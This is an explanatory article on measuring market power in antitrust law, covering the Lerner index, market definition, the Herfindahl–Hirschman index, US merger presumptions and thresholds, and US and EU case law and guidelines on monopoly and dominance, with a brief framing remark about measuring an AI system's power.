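# Market share and concentration indices as measures of market power, and what their record means for measuring an AI system's power

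## Market power, market share and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Market power is a seller's ability to profit from holding its price above the competitive level, or its quality below that level. Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, exists largely to limit it. Courts and enforcement agencies can rarely observe market power itself, so they use proxies, which are related quantities they can measure. The most common are market share, which is one firm's fraction of the market, and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which combines all the firms' shares into a single number. Measuring an AI system's power is difficult for a similar reason, since power of any sort is an ability and may leave little trace until someone uses it.

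The "competitive level" in the definition comes from a textbook case in which many sellers offer the same product and buyers can switch freely. No seller can then charge more than the others, and competition pushes the price down to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Real markets are seldom like this, so almost every seller has a little market power in the strict sense. A corner shop that stays open until midnight can charge more for milk than a supermarket, though it may well earn less profit because it sells so little. Antitrust enforcers care about market power that is large and lasting.

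### The Lerner index

In 1934 the economist Abba Lerner proposed to measure market power by the gap between price and marginal cost. With P for price and MC for marginal cost, the Lerner index is

L = (P − MC) / P

The Lerner index is 0 when price equals marginal cost and approaches 1 as marginal cost becomes a negligible part of the price. If a cement plant sells a tonne for $100 and one more tonne costs $60 to make, its Lerner index is 0.4. The markup, price divided by marginal cost, is another form of the same information. Here it is 1.67, meaning the price is 67 percent above marginal cost.

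For a single seller that maximises its profit, the index depends only on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. Write P(q) for the price at which the seller can sell q units, and C(q) for the cost of making them. Profit is P(q)·q − C(q). At the most profitable quantity a tiny increase in output adds nothing to profit, so the derivative is zero:

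P + q·(dP/dq) − MC = 0

The first term is the money that the extra unit brings in. The second is negative: to sell the extra unit the firm has to lower its price slightly, and it loses that amount on every other unit as well. Rearranging and dividing by P gives

(P − MC) / P = −(q/P)·(dP/dq) = 1/ε

where ε is the elasticity, written as a positive number. If $100 is the cement plant's best price, then, it must face an elasticity of 1/0.4 = 2.5, and a 1 percent price rise would cost it about 2.5 percent of its sales. Buyers with few alternatives have a low elasticity, and the seller's index is correspondingly high. The same algebra applies to a firm with rivals, provided that ε describes the demand facing that firm, which is usually much more elastic than demand in the market as a whole.

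Most of the argument over proxies arises because economists usually cannot calculate the Lerner index from a company's accounts. The index requires marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, but accounts record what a firm spent over a quarter or a year, from which an analyst can compute only an average cost. One more passenger on a half-empty train costs the operator almost nothing, while one more on a full train may require another carriage, and the accounts do not distinguish the two cases.

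Elasticity is no easier to measure. It describes how buyers would respond if only the price changed, but sales records seldom isolate the effect of price. Ice cream prices and sales may both rise in a hot week, and an analyst who ignored the weather would conclude that higher prices make people buy more. Statistical methods can separate these effects, but they need good data and strong assumptions. Even an accurately measured Lerner index can mislead. A software firm's marginal cost is close to zero, so its index is close to 1 at any positive price, even if it faces fierce competition and needs that price to recover the cost of writing the software.

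### The relevant market and the hypothetical monopolist test

Market shares are harder to obtain than they look because they depend on the relevant market, which is the set of products and places within which a court or agency counts shares in a particular case. A cement plant might make 60 percent of the sales within fifty miles and 2 percent of the sales in the country. Shares also depend on what analysts count, which can be revenue, units sold, production capacity or, for some online services, time spent. A maker of expensive watches will have a far larger share of revenue than of watches sold.

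*Market Definition*, part of the merger guidelines that the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023, lists four ways to identify a relevant market. The agencies may use direct evidence that the merging firms compete substantially with each other, or direct evidence that a firm is exercising market power. They may also use what lawyers call practical indicia, such as distinct customers, distinct prices and whether people in the industry regard the product as a separate business. The fourth way is the hypothetical monopolist test.

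The idea behind this test is that market shares can indicate power only if a 100 percent share would confer some power. The economist Morris Adelman set it out in a 1959 law review article, and the Justice Department's 1982 merger guidelines made it standard practice.

1. The analyst picks a narrow candidate market, say cement from the plants in one valley.
2. The analyst imagines that one profit-maximising firm, free from price regulation, is the only present and future seller of everything in the candidate market.
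3. The terms on which everyone else sells products outside the candidate market stay fixed.
4. The question is then whether this imaginary firm would impose a small but significant and lasting price rise on at least one of its products. The agencies often use 5 percent. A comparable worsening of quality, service or innovation also counts.
5. If it would, the candidate is a relevant market. If it would not, because too many buyers would go elsewhere, the analyst adds the products or places they would turn to and repeats the exercise.

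In a merger case, the agencies normally measure the price rise from the price that would prevail without the merger. For a firm that may already be dominant, they can start from a more competitive price, because a price that already includes a monopoly profit can make the market look too wide.

The cement plant illustrates the fourth step. If it raises its price from $100 to $105, its profit on each tonne rises from $40 to $45, so it breaks even if it loses one ninth of its sales, or 11.1 percent. Economists call this figure the critical loss. At an elasticity of 2.5, the plant would lose about 12.5 percent of its sales, so the increase would reduce its profit, as one would expect if it had already chosen its most profitable price. But the hypothetical monopolist also owns the other plants in the valley. For every 100 tonnes the first plant used to sell, the monopolist loses $500 of profit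 on the 12.5 tonnes that plant loses and gains $437.50 on the 87.5 it keeps, a shortfall of $62.50. If the other plants also earn $40 a tonne, the monopolist breaks even when they pick up one eighth of the lost sales.

A price rise may therefore be profitable even if most of the departing buyers leave the candidate market altogether, a point the U.S. Department of Justice makes in general terms. According to the agencies, high margins normally indicate that buyers are not very sensitive to price, unless the firms are coordinating, so the predicted loss of sales is small. This answers firms that argue for a wider market on the grounds that high margins make each lost sale more costly, so the critical loss is small and no monopolist would risk a price rise. The agencies treat such break-even calculations as informative but not decisive, because the test concerns the price that a profit-maximising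 firm would actually choose.

The test screens out markets that are too narrow, but more than one market can pass it. If the valley passes, a larger region around it may pass as well. The 1992 merger guidelines chose the smallest group that passed. The 2023 guidelines have no such rule. A merger can have several relevant markets, some inside others, and the agencies can challenge it over harm in any one of them. Where sellers negotiate with each buyer separately, a market can be as narrow as a single customer. The agencies consider only buyers' ability to switch when they draw the boundary. Later, when they calculate shares or study entry, they consider what other suppliers might do.

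### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Once the market has a boundary and each firm has a share, the HHI takes a minute to compute. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms, and it runs from near 0, for a market with a great many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Take six firms with shares of 30, 20, 15, 15, 10 and 10 percent:

900 + 400 + 225 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 1,950

If the firm with 20 percent buys one of the firms with 10 percent, and their shares add up, the index rises by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 2,350. For any pair of firms, the increase is twice the product of their shares, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab. Merger guidelines set thresholds for both the level of the index and the size of this increase.

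Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. The market in the example is about as concentrated as one with 5.1 equal-sized firms before the merger and 4.3 after it.

Before the HHI, economists and enforcers mostly used the four-firm concentration ratio, the combined share of the four largest firms. The Justice Department's 1968 merger guidelines relied on it, and the 1982 guidelines replaced it with the HHI. A merger between the two largest firms in the example instead would show the older measure's weakness.

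| | Before any merger | 20 and 10 merge | 30 and 20 merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares (percent) | 30, 20, 15, 15, 10, 10 | 30, 30, 15, 15, 10 | 50, 15, 15, 10, 10 |
| Four-firm total | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| HHI | 1,950 | 2,350 | 3,150 |

The four-firm total rises by 10 points in both cases, although only one merger creates a firm with half the market. The HHI rises three times as much for the larger merger. Because the HHI squares each share, a firm with 1 percent of the market adds only one point, so poor data on the smallest firms has very little effect on the index.

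The index was first used to study foreign trade, not market power. In a 1945 book about how states turn trade into political power, the economist Albert Hirschman used a version of it to measure how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. He took the square root of the sum of squared shares. Orris Herfindahl arrived at the version without the root in his 1950 doctoral thesis on the American steel industry.

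Squaring the shares has a theoretical justification, but only in a particular model. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's model of 1838, firms sell an identical product, and each chooses how much to produce while taking its rivals' output as given. The derivation is the same as for the single seller, except that each firm bears only its own part of the price fall. A firm with share s (as a fraction) therefore has a Lerner index of s/ε, where ε is now the elasticity of demand in the whole market. The average of the firms' indices, weighted by share, is the sum of the squared shares divided by ε. For the six firms above and an elasticity of 2, that is 0.195/2, or roughly 0.1. In this model, average market power can therefore be calculated from the HHI once the elasticity is known. The formula no longer holds when products differ or when firms compete by setting prices.

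Errors in the market definition also carry over into the HHI. If five firms each have 20 percent of national sales, the national index is 2,000. But if each firm is the only seller in its own region, and buyers cannot shop across regions, there are really five separate markets, each with an index of 10,000.

### The laws and the agencies

The two most important American statutes are the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a firm to monopolise a market or attempt to do so; a violation requires wrongful conduct as well as size. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The Justice Department and the FTC share enforcement. The FTC was for a long time the more independent of the two, but a Supreme Court decision has left it as beholden to the White House as the Department,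 according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. In the European Union, the European Commission enforces the main rules. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans the abuse of a dominant position, for example by predatory pricing or refusal to supply, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU guidelines reshape battlefield for monopolies and fair competition* (2026). Dominance is the EU term for market power great enough to give a firm special duties, and its nearest American equivalent is "monopoly power". Under the EU's 2004 merger regulation, the Commission can stop a merger that would significantly impede effective competition.

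The agencies also publish merger guidelines, which do not bind American courts but show how enforcers think. The American guidelines of 2010 had market power as their unifying theme, but the Congressional Research Service (2024) finds that the 2023 guidelines shift the emphasis to market structure. The European draft guidelines of April 2026, by contrast, keep market power as the organising concept and apply it to quality, innovation and investment as well as price (National Law Review, *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, 2026). At the start of December 2026, ABC Color's *Bruselas "afina" la versión final de las normas que buscan impulsar campeones* (2026) reported that the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, expected the final text before the end of the year.

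Such differences reflect an old dispute among economists and lawyers over what to use as a proxy for power. They have given five main answers. The traditional one is concentration, meaning the number of sellers and the size of their shares. Some critics of that measure look at entry conditions instead, because even a sole seller has little room to raise its price if rivals can enter quickly and leave without loss. Many economists prefer to estimate directly how a merger or practice affects prices. Others look for control of a chokepoint, an input or access route that other firms need and cannot easily replace. Some think price is too narrow a concern, because a large company can also have power over its workers, its suppliers and the politics of the country it operates in.

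## The case for presuming harm when mergers concentrate a market

American courts presume that a merger is unlawful if it substantially increases concentration in an already concentrated market. The merging firms must then produce evidence that it will do no serious harm. Lawyers call this rule the structural presumption. Its defenders cite both economic theory and the expense of proving harm any other way.

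### Concentration and margins in Cournot's model

The theory begins with Cournot's model, in which each firm takes its rivals' output as given. Say that firm i produces qᵢ at a constant marginal cost of cᵢ, and that Q is the output of all the firms together. At the firm's most profitable output,

P − cᵢ + qᵢ·(dP/dQ) = 0

Dividing by P and rearranging gives the firm's Lerner index:

Lᵢ = (P − cᵢ)/P = −(qᵢ/Q)·(Q/P)·(dP/dQ) = sᵢ/ε

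Here sᵢ is the firm's share as a fraction and ε is again the elasticity of demand in the whole market. The average for the market, weighted by share, is

Σ sᵢ·Lᵢ = Σ sᵢ²/ε = H/ε

H is the HHI on a scale of 0 to 1. The economists Keith Cowling and Michael Waterson published a more general version in 1976. The Justice Department and the FTC still cite it to support the presumption, for instance in *The Use of Structural Presumptions in Antitrust*, a note the OECD published in 2024.

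If the elasticity is 1.5, the six firms in the earlier example, with shares of 30, 20, 15, 15, 10 and 10 percent, have an average Lerner index of 0.195/1.5, or 0.13. If the firm with 20 percent buys one of the firms with 10 percent and keeps all of both firms' sales, the average rises to 0.235/1.5, or 0.157.

The merged firm would not keep all those sales. While the two firms were separate, each ignored how its own output lowered the price the other received. The merged firm takes that effect into account, so it produces less than the two did before. The price rises, and the other four firms produce more in response.

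The size of the effect depends on costs, which the shares imply. In this model a firm with share s has a marginal cost of P(1 − s/ε). At a price of $100, that is $80 for the largest firm, $86.67 for the firm with 20 percent, $90 for the two with 15 percent and $93.33 for the two with 10 percent. Adding up the firms' profit conditions gives a formula for the price when there are n firms:

P = (sum of marginal costs) / (n − 1/ε)

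If the merged firm moves all its production to the cheaper plant, the remaining five costs add up to $440, and the price becomes 440/4.333, or $101.54. The merged firm ends up with 22 percent of the market instead of 30, the HHI is about 2,220, and the average Lerner index is 0.148. Buyers pay about 1.5 percent more. Holding the shares fixed correctly predicts that the average margin rises, but overstates the rise by almost half.

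The same algebra gives the cost saving needed to keep the price from rising. To sell 30 percent of the market's output at $100, the merged firm would need a marginal cost of $80, about 8 percent below that of its lower-cost plant. This figure depends on the two firms' shares and the elasticity of demand, not on how rivals divide the remaining 70 percent. Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston argued from results of this kind in 2022 that agencies worried about the merged firm's own pricing should look at the rise in the HHI and ignore its level.

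The merger in the example would reduce the partners' joint profit by about 4 percent, because they would lose more from their rivals' expansion than they would gain from the higher price. This is awkward for anyone who wants to rest the whole presumption on Cournot. Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds showed in 1983 that many mergers in the simple model are unprofitable. The usual reply is that real firms can combine their capacity when they merge, rather than just close a plant. If that lowers the cost of producing a given amount, a merger can be profitable and still raise the price. Even so, the example suggests that firms that do merge expect either lower costs or softer competition, which the simple model leaves out.

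### Collusion among a few sellers

Competition can weaken when the remaining firms stop undercutting one another. Together they would earn the most by charging the monopoly price, but each could earn still more by secretly cutting its own price while the others held theirs. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that a cartel's survival depends mainly on whether its members can detect such cheating. They usually have to infer it from lost customers, who may have left for other reasons. A seller with only two rivals can suspect one of them when it loses business unexpectedly, but in a market of thirty sellers the loss may be random.

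Game theorists later put the temptation to cheat into a simple formula. Suppose that n equal firms share a monopoly profit of M in each period. A firm that undercuts the rest takes nearly all of M once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. A firm that cooperates earns M/n in every period. If it values a dollar in the next period at δ dollars now, the whole stream is worth M/(n(1 − δ)), and cooperation pays as long as

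δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The minimum value of δ needed for collusion is 0.5 for two firms, 0.80 for five and 0.83 for six, so collusion becomes easier as the number of firms falls. But the formula doesn't justify a threshold at any particular number of firms. At ordinary interest rates, δ is above 0.99 for a period of one month, which would let dozens of firms collude. If cartels of dozens are rare, the main reasons must be the difficulty of detecting cheating, which Stigler described, and the difficulty of agreeing on a price at all.

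The argument matters for mergers because collusion without an agreement is hard to prosecute under antitrust law. In their note to the OECD, the American agencies rely on the economists Jonathan Baker and Joseph Farrell, who distinguish "purposive" coordination, which ranges from a price-fixing conspiracy to a tacit understanding, from "non-purposive" coordination, in which each firm sets its price independently but expects its rivals to react, and prices settle at a similarly high level. Prosecutors can do much less about the non-purposive kind than about a conspiracy, so the best opportunity to prevent the harm may come before the merger.

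### The cost of proving harm

A merger case requires predicting what the merger will do, and the merging firms hold most of the evidence. They know their costs, their plans and their customers far better than an agency can after a few months of investigation. A presumption puts the burden of producing evidence on the side that has it. It also helps a company's lawyers work out, before a deal is signed, whether an agency is likely to challenge it. Agencies can then spend their limited budgets on the mergers most likely to do harm.

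The legal economist Steven Salop has defended merger presumptions in terms of decision theory. Let p be the probability that a merger is harmful, H the loss to buyers if it is, and B the gain to buyers if it is not. A court that wants to minimise the expected loss should block the merger when

p > B / (B + H)

If a merger's potential harm is twice its potential benefit, a court should block it when the chance that it is harmful exceeds one in three. Market shares give a cheap first estimate of that chance. The court should demand further evidence only if it might change the decision and is worth the cost of collecting.

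The strength of this argument depends on how predictable the shares are. The parties may spend months in court arguing over the market's boundary before anyone can calculate a share, so the presumption saves the most effort where everyone roughly agrees on who competes with whom.

### The rise of the presumption, 1963 to 1968

The Supreme Court created the presumption in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963). The second and third largest commercial banks in the Philadelphia area planned a merger that would have given them at least 30 percent of the local market and raised the combined share of the two largest banks from 44 to 59 percent. The Court held that a merger of this kind was "so inherently likely to lessen competition substantially" that judges must stop it unless the evidence clearly showed otherwise. It wanted to spare courts, in suitable cases, "elaborate proof of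 market structure, market behavior, or probable anticompetitive effects". The Court set no minimum share but said that 30 percent was enough.

Three years later, in *United States v. Von's Grocery* (1966), the Court went much further and condemned a merger between two Los Angeles supermarket chains that together had 7.5 percent of the city's grocery sales. The merger could have raised the HHI by at most about 28 points, however the chains split that share. The majority worried that the number of single-store grocers in the city had been falling for a decade. Justice Potter Stewart complained in dissent that the only consistency he could find in such cases was that "the Government always wins".

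The Justice Department's first merger guidelines, in 1968, were nearly as strict. In a market where the four largest firms had at least 75 percent of sales, the Department would ordinarily challenge a merger between two firms with 4 percent each, or a purchase by a firm with 15 percent of a firm with 1 percent. In less concentrated markets, the thresholds were 5 percent each, or 25 percent for the buyer and 1 percent for the firm it bought.

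### The retreat, and how rebuttal works

In *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), the government challenged a merger of two coal producers by relying on their shares of past production. But electric utilities bought most of their coal under long-term contracts, so a producer's ability to compete depended on its uncommitted reserves, and one of the two had hardly any. The Court let the merger stand. Shares could still establish a case, but merging firms could defeat it by showing that the shares gave a misleading picture of future competition.

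The Supreme Court has not ruled on the merits of a merger since 1975, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024), so lower courts have worked out the details. They follow a procedure set out by the federal appeals court in Washington in *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990). If the government shows that the merger would produce undue concentration in a properly defined market, the court presumes harm. The merging firms must then produce evidence that the figures overstate the danger. If they do, the government must provide further proof of harm, and it bears the burden of persuading the judge throughout.

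In *Baker Hughes* the defendants won despite high concentration. The market was so small that a few contracts could greatly change market shares, and the buyers were sophisticated companies that could play suppliers off against each other. The government had argued that defendants could rebut its case only by clearly showing that new competitors would enter quickly and effectively. The judges thought this too demanding and preferred a sliding scale, with defendants needing more evidence when the statistics against them were stronger. The *Philadelphia* opinion had required evidence "clearly showing" that a merger was harmless, so the newer rule made the presumption much easier to overcome.

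Merging firms can also argue that one of them would otherwise go out of business. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes how demanding this defence is. The firm must show a grave probability of failure and little or no prospect of rescue through bankruptcy. The FTC also appears to take seriously the search for a buyer that would harm competition less. Fairfield Medical Center, an Ohio hospital that lost more than $37 million on its operations in 2025, agreed to join OhioHealth, a local competitor with 16 hospitals. The FTC doubted that Fairfield had looked hard enough for other buyers and asked it to search again. Fairfield eventually found Adena Health, which had no hospital in the area.

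### Thresholds from 1982 to 2023

The 1982 guidelines, the first to use the HHI, were much more lenient than their predecessors. Above an HHI of 1,800, the Department was likely to challenge a merger that raised the index by 100 points or more. Between 1,000 and 1,800, it was more likely than not to challenge a merger that raised the index by more than 100 points, and below 1,000 it would seldom act. A separate clause applied when a leading firm with at least 35 percent of the market, and about twice the size of the next largest firm, bought any firm with at least 1 percent.

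In 1992 the agencies dropped the leading-firm clause and expressed the upper HHI threshold as a presumption. In 2010 they raised the levels to an HHI of 2,500 and an increase of 200, closer to where they had actually been bringing cases. They also wrote that they would not ordinarily challenge a merger that left the HHI below 1,500 or raised it by less than 100.

The 2023 guidelines restored the levels of 1,800 and 100 and omitted both assurances. They also added a presumption against any merger that creates a firm with more than 30 percent of the market and raises the HHI by more than 100. The table applies each version to the merger of the firms with 20 and 10 percent, which raises the HHI from 1,950 to 2,350.

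| Guidelines | Main threshold for a challenge or presumption | Merger of 20 and 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Four-firm total of 75 percent or more, and shares of at least 4 and 4, 10 and 2, or 15 and 1 | Caught |
| 1982 | HHI above 1,800, rise of 100 or more | Caught |
| 1992 | HHI above 1,800, rise above 100 | Caught |
| 2010 | HHI above 2,500, rise above 200 | Not caught |
| 2023 | HHI above 1,800, or merged share above 30 percent, with a rise above 100 in either case | Caught by the HHI test |

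If firms are of equal size before a merger, one that reduces their number from seven to six is presumed harmful under the 2023 thresholds, because it brings the HHI to 1,837. Under the 2010 thresholds, a merger from five firms to four, with an HHI of 2,800, was presumed harmful, but one from six to five, with an HHI of 2,222, was not.

The 30 percent test can flag mergers that the HHI test would miss. Suppose a firm with 29 percent of a market buys one with 2 percent, and 69 other firms have 1 percent each. The HHI after the merger is only 1,030, but the merged firm has 31 percent and the index has risen by 116. The merged firm's ability to raise its price would depend on how quickly its 69 rivals could expand, which neither test measures.

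### The dispute over the 2023 guidelines

Several prominent economists and lawyers objected to the 2023 text, mostly while it was still a draft. Carl Shapiro, an economist who helped write the 2010 guidelines, thought the agencies were wrong to stop treating market power as the central concern. A merger that removes a competitor always reduces competition in some sense, and in his view, asking about market power separates the harmful mergers from the rest. Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, found that the draft did not explain what counted as competitive harm. Dennis Carlton, formerly the Justice Department's chief antitrust economist, accused the agencies of giving economics less weight and relying on legal precedent instead.

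The agencies partly gave way to the criticism about market power by including a passage in the final text explaining that mergers which substantially lessen competition "increase, extend, or entrench market power". But the Congressional Research Service points out that "competition" remains the main concept, and market power is treated as a consequence of losing it. A court would still have to decide what to do about a merger that concentrated a market but left buyers better off.

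Some critics also doubt that the new share test follows from *Philadelphia National Bank*, the source of its 30 percent figure. The Court combined that share with a significant increase in concentration, and the merger raised the HHI by roughly 600 points. The 2023 test requires a rise of only 100 points. This seems a fair objection to the claim that the test merely restates the law, but it does not show that 100 points is a bad threshold for a policy.

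The agencies emphasise the word "may" in Section 7 of the Clayton Act. Congress wanted to stop concentration early, and the courts require only an appreciable danger of harm. The agencies said they returned to the thresholds of 1,800 and 100 because experience since 2010 had shown that the older levels better reflected both the law and the risk. In their note to the OECD, they add that 26 economists, including former heads of the agencies' economic teams, endorsed the presumption in a joint paper. The note also cites studies in which mergers that raised concentration more also raised prices more.

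Cournot's model gives good reason to worry about a large increase in the HHI, but much less reason to insist on a particular level. The level matters mainly because of the risk of collusion, for which theory offers no precise threshold. Choosing between thresholds of 1,800 and 2,500 is therefore largely a judgment about how many harmless mergers to investigate or block in order to catch one more harmful one.

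In February 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the new Republican chairman of the FTC, told his staff that the previous administration's guidelines would remain in force. He argued that guidelines are of little use to businesses or courts if every administration rewrites them. In the third quarter of 2026, Mondaq's account of the Fairfield sale still referred to them as the agencies' guidelines.

Courts have been fairly receptive to the presumption. In January 2024 a federal judge in New York found that the FTC had established its case against IQVIA, a health data company buying a rival in advertising to doctors, based on the HHI and a share above 30 percent. The judge rejected the defendants' argument that courts had repudiated the presumption, saying that binding precedent directly contradicted it. In October 2024 another judge of the same court, considering the merger of the handbag makers Tapestry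 and Capri, called the 2023 guidelines "persuasive" on the appropriate level of the HHI. Even without the guidelines, older case law would have supported a presumption if the figures were high enough.

### The European share bands

The European Commission has used concentration more cautiously. Its 2004 guidelines on mergers between competitors describe HHI levels at which it is unlikely to find a problem, such as a level above 2,000 with a rise of less than 150. But the guidelines state that these figures create no presumption that a merger is harmful or harmless.

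The Commission's draft of 30 April 2026 sorts market shares into five bands, which the National Law Review lists as follows:

| Market share | Description in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10 percent | Low |
| 10 to just under 25 percent | Moderate |
| 25 to just under 40 percent | Material |
| 40 to just under 50 percent | High |
| 50 percent or more | Very high |

The merged firm with 30 percent in the earlier example would have a "material" share. This would not by itself prove harm, because the bands are only reference points for a wider assessment that includes entry barriers and the intensity of competition. Under the draft, a merger between competitors is unlikely to be a problem if their combined share is below 25 percent, or if it is below 50 percent and the HHI rises only slightly, according to Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU*. Baker McKenzie's *The Commission's Proposed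 Merger Guidelines* (2026) nevertheless expects such safe harbours to carry less weight than before. It argues that the draft gives the Commission more discretion, which could make it easier to intervene in some cases.

ABC Color reported that at the start of December 2026 Ribera's staff were still clarifying parts of the draft, including those on innovation, and that she thought the Commission would probably adopt it within days. *Η ΕΕ αλλάζει τους κανόνες των συγχωνεύσεων*, on the Greek business site newmoney, cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission would approve the text early the following week.

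## Market share thresholds for monopoly and dominance

Merger law is mainly concerned with how much a deal would change concentration, but when a single firm is accused of abusing its power, a court must decide whether it already has enough power for the law to apply. Monopolisation under Section 2 of the Sherman Act requires monopoly power, and Article 102 of the EU treaty applies only to dominant firms. A discount or exclusive contract that is lawful for a small company can therefore be unlawful for a monopolist or dominant firm. Courts usually begin with the firm's market share.

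### Three ways of counting aluminium

The best-known American thresholds come from *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, a case against Alcoa, then the only producer of new aluminium in the United States. Judge Learned Hand (1945), writing for the federal appeals court in New York, held that a share above 90 percent was enough for a monopoly. He doubted that 60 or 64 percent would be enough and was certain that 33 percent was not. He offered no precedent or calculation for these thresholds.

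All three figures were estimates of Alcoa's share. They differed in whether they counted two kinds of ingot, the blocks of metal that manufacturers buy. One was the ingot that Alcoa made into finished or half-finished products instead of selling, which was much of its output. The other was "secondary" ingot, which some seventeen other companies made from scrap and sold. The quantities in this table are invented, but they give shares close to those in the case. Alcoa produces 90 tonnes of ingot and sells 25 of them, importers sell 10 tonnes, and the makers of secondary ingot sell 40.

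| Metal counted | Calculation | Alcoa's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ingot Alcoa sold, imports and secondary | 25/75 | 33 percent |
| All Alcoa's ingot, imports and secondary | 90/140 | 64 percent |
| All Alcoa's ingot and imports | 90/100 | 90 percent |

The trial judge had chosen the first count, and Hand chose the last. He included the ingot that Alcoa used itself because that use directly affected the ingot market. Nearly all ingot ends up in products, so every product that Alcoa made reduced other manufacturers' need for ingot.

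Hand's reason for leaving out secondary ingot is more debatable. He accepted that for most purposes it competed on nearly equal terms with new metal, usually at a cent or two less per pound, and that it probably limited the price of new metal. But the scrap came from metal that Alcoa had once produced. Hand reasoned that a far-sighted Alcoa would have set its output knowing that some of the metal would return to compete with it, and that it therefore controlled both supplies over a period of years. He compared Alcoa to the owner of a country's only iron ore, who would have a monopoly even though scrap iron limited the price.

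The weakness of this argument is that discarded products took between five and twenty-five years to return as scrap. If Alcoa discounted future profits at 10 percent a year, a dollar lost to scrap after five years would count for 62 cents, and a dollar lost after twenty-five years for only 9 cents. It had little reason to limit production to avoid scrap from the longest-lived goods. The scrap on sale in 1935 also limited the price Alcoa could charge that year, whatever it had planned in 1915. Hand's reasoning works better for factory clippings, which could return much sooner.

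Hand also found it hard to deny that the threat of more imports had kept Alcoa's price down, though the tariff and transport costs left the company some room to raise it. Over half a century Alcoa had earned only about 10 percent a year on its capital. Hand thought this a reasonable return for such a risky industry, but nobody could say how much of it came from ingot. In his view, Congress had forbidden all monopolies, even those that charged fair prices. American courts therefore took their 90 percent figure from a case in which the evidence on prices and profits was weak.

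Having a monopoly was not in itself illegal. Hand made an exception for a firm that had outlasted its rivals through skill, or whose market had room for only one plant. Alcoa did not qualify, because it had repeatedly expanded its capacity ahead of demand and left no opening for other producers.

### The American range

In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that judges could ordinarily infer monopoly power from a predominant market share. Grinnell controlled companies that monitored burglar and fire alarms from central stations. Together they had 87 percent of the national business in stations approved by insurers, and the Court had no doubt that this share showed monopoly power. Justice Abe Fortas complained in dissent that the majority had tailored the market to fit the defendants. That market excluded watchmen and unapproved alarm services, and it was national even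 though each station served only the surrounding area.

In *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), the Court considered a hospital near New Orleans that required surgical patients to use one firm of anaesthetists. About 30 percent of patients living in the parish went to that hospital, and the Court thought this share too low to show that the hospital could force the anaesthetists on patients. The claim was tying, which requires less market power than monopolisation, so a 30 percent share would be even weaker evidence of monopoly. The Court had presumed harm from the Philadelphia bank merger at the same percentage, but that case concerned the loss of a competitor.

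Lower courts have not settled on a single figure between the shares in those two cases. The American law firm Paul, Weiss (2024) puts the usual level at more than 70 percent, combined with high barriers to entry. In 1989, a federal appeals court in Denver put the minimum at 70 to 80 percent, and in 1997 one in California wrote that courts generally required 65 percent. Courts rarely find monopoly power when a firm's share is below 50 percent.

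Attempted monopolisation requires only a dangerous probability of success, so courts accept lower market shares. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Virginia proposed a rough scale. It said judges should presumptively reject claims against firms with less than 30 percent of the market. They should usually reject claims against firms with between 30 and 50 percent, unless the conduct was especially likely to produce a monopoly or especially objectionable. Above 50 percent, a claim could succeed if the plaintiff proved the other elements.

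### The European cases

The Court of Justice gave the standard definition of dominance in *United Brands* (1978). It held that a dominant firm can behave "to an appreciable extent" independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. Even a monopolist sells less when it raises its price, so no firm is wholly independent of its customers. Courts must therefore judge how much independence amounts to dominance.

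United Brands had 40 to 45 percent of the market, but the Court did not think this decisive. The Court also relied on the company's plantations, refrigerated ships and well-known brand, and on its having a market share several times that of its nearest rival. When the company argued that it had been losing money on bananas, the Court replied that a firm could make losses for a time and still be dominant.

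In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), a case about vitamins, the Court held that a very large share, kept for some time, is by itself evidence of dominance except in exceptional circumstances. The Court reasoned that customers cannot avoid dealing with such a supplier when smaller rivals cannot expand quickly enough to replace it. Roche had 47 percent of vitamin A sales, and its two closest rivals had 27 and 18 percent. The Court found Roche dominant in vitamin A, relying on this gap and on Roche's technical lead and sales network. For vitamin B3, the Court annulled the Commission's finding of dominance for lack of evidence.

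The 50 percent threshold comes from *AKZO* (1991), which concerned a chemical company's attempt to drive out a small British competitor. AKZO's share had stayed at about 50 percent for several years and equalled its rivals' combined share. The Court treated 50 percent as a very large share, so AKZO had to show exceptional circumstances. The Court also mentioned AKZO's marketing organisation and its knowledge of chemical safety.

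In *British Airways* (2003), a lower EU court held that the airline was dominant as a buyer of travel agents' services in the United Kingdom, although its share of the tickets sold through agents had fallen from 46 to 39.7 percent during the 1990s. It was still several times larger than any rival, and the agents depended heavily on the income they earned from it.

### The guidelines of September 2026

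On 3 September 2026 the European Commission adopted its first full guidelines on when dominant firms exclude rivals unlawfully. They took effect on 10 October and replaced a statement of enforcement priorities from the late 2000s, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026). Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), a share of 50 percent or more over a sustained period is by itself evidence of dominance, unless the circumstances are exceptional. The Commission does not specify how many years the period must last. Below 50 percent, other factors become particularly relevant, such as the number and strength of the firm's competitors. Below 40 percent, dominance is "generally unlikely".

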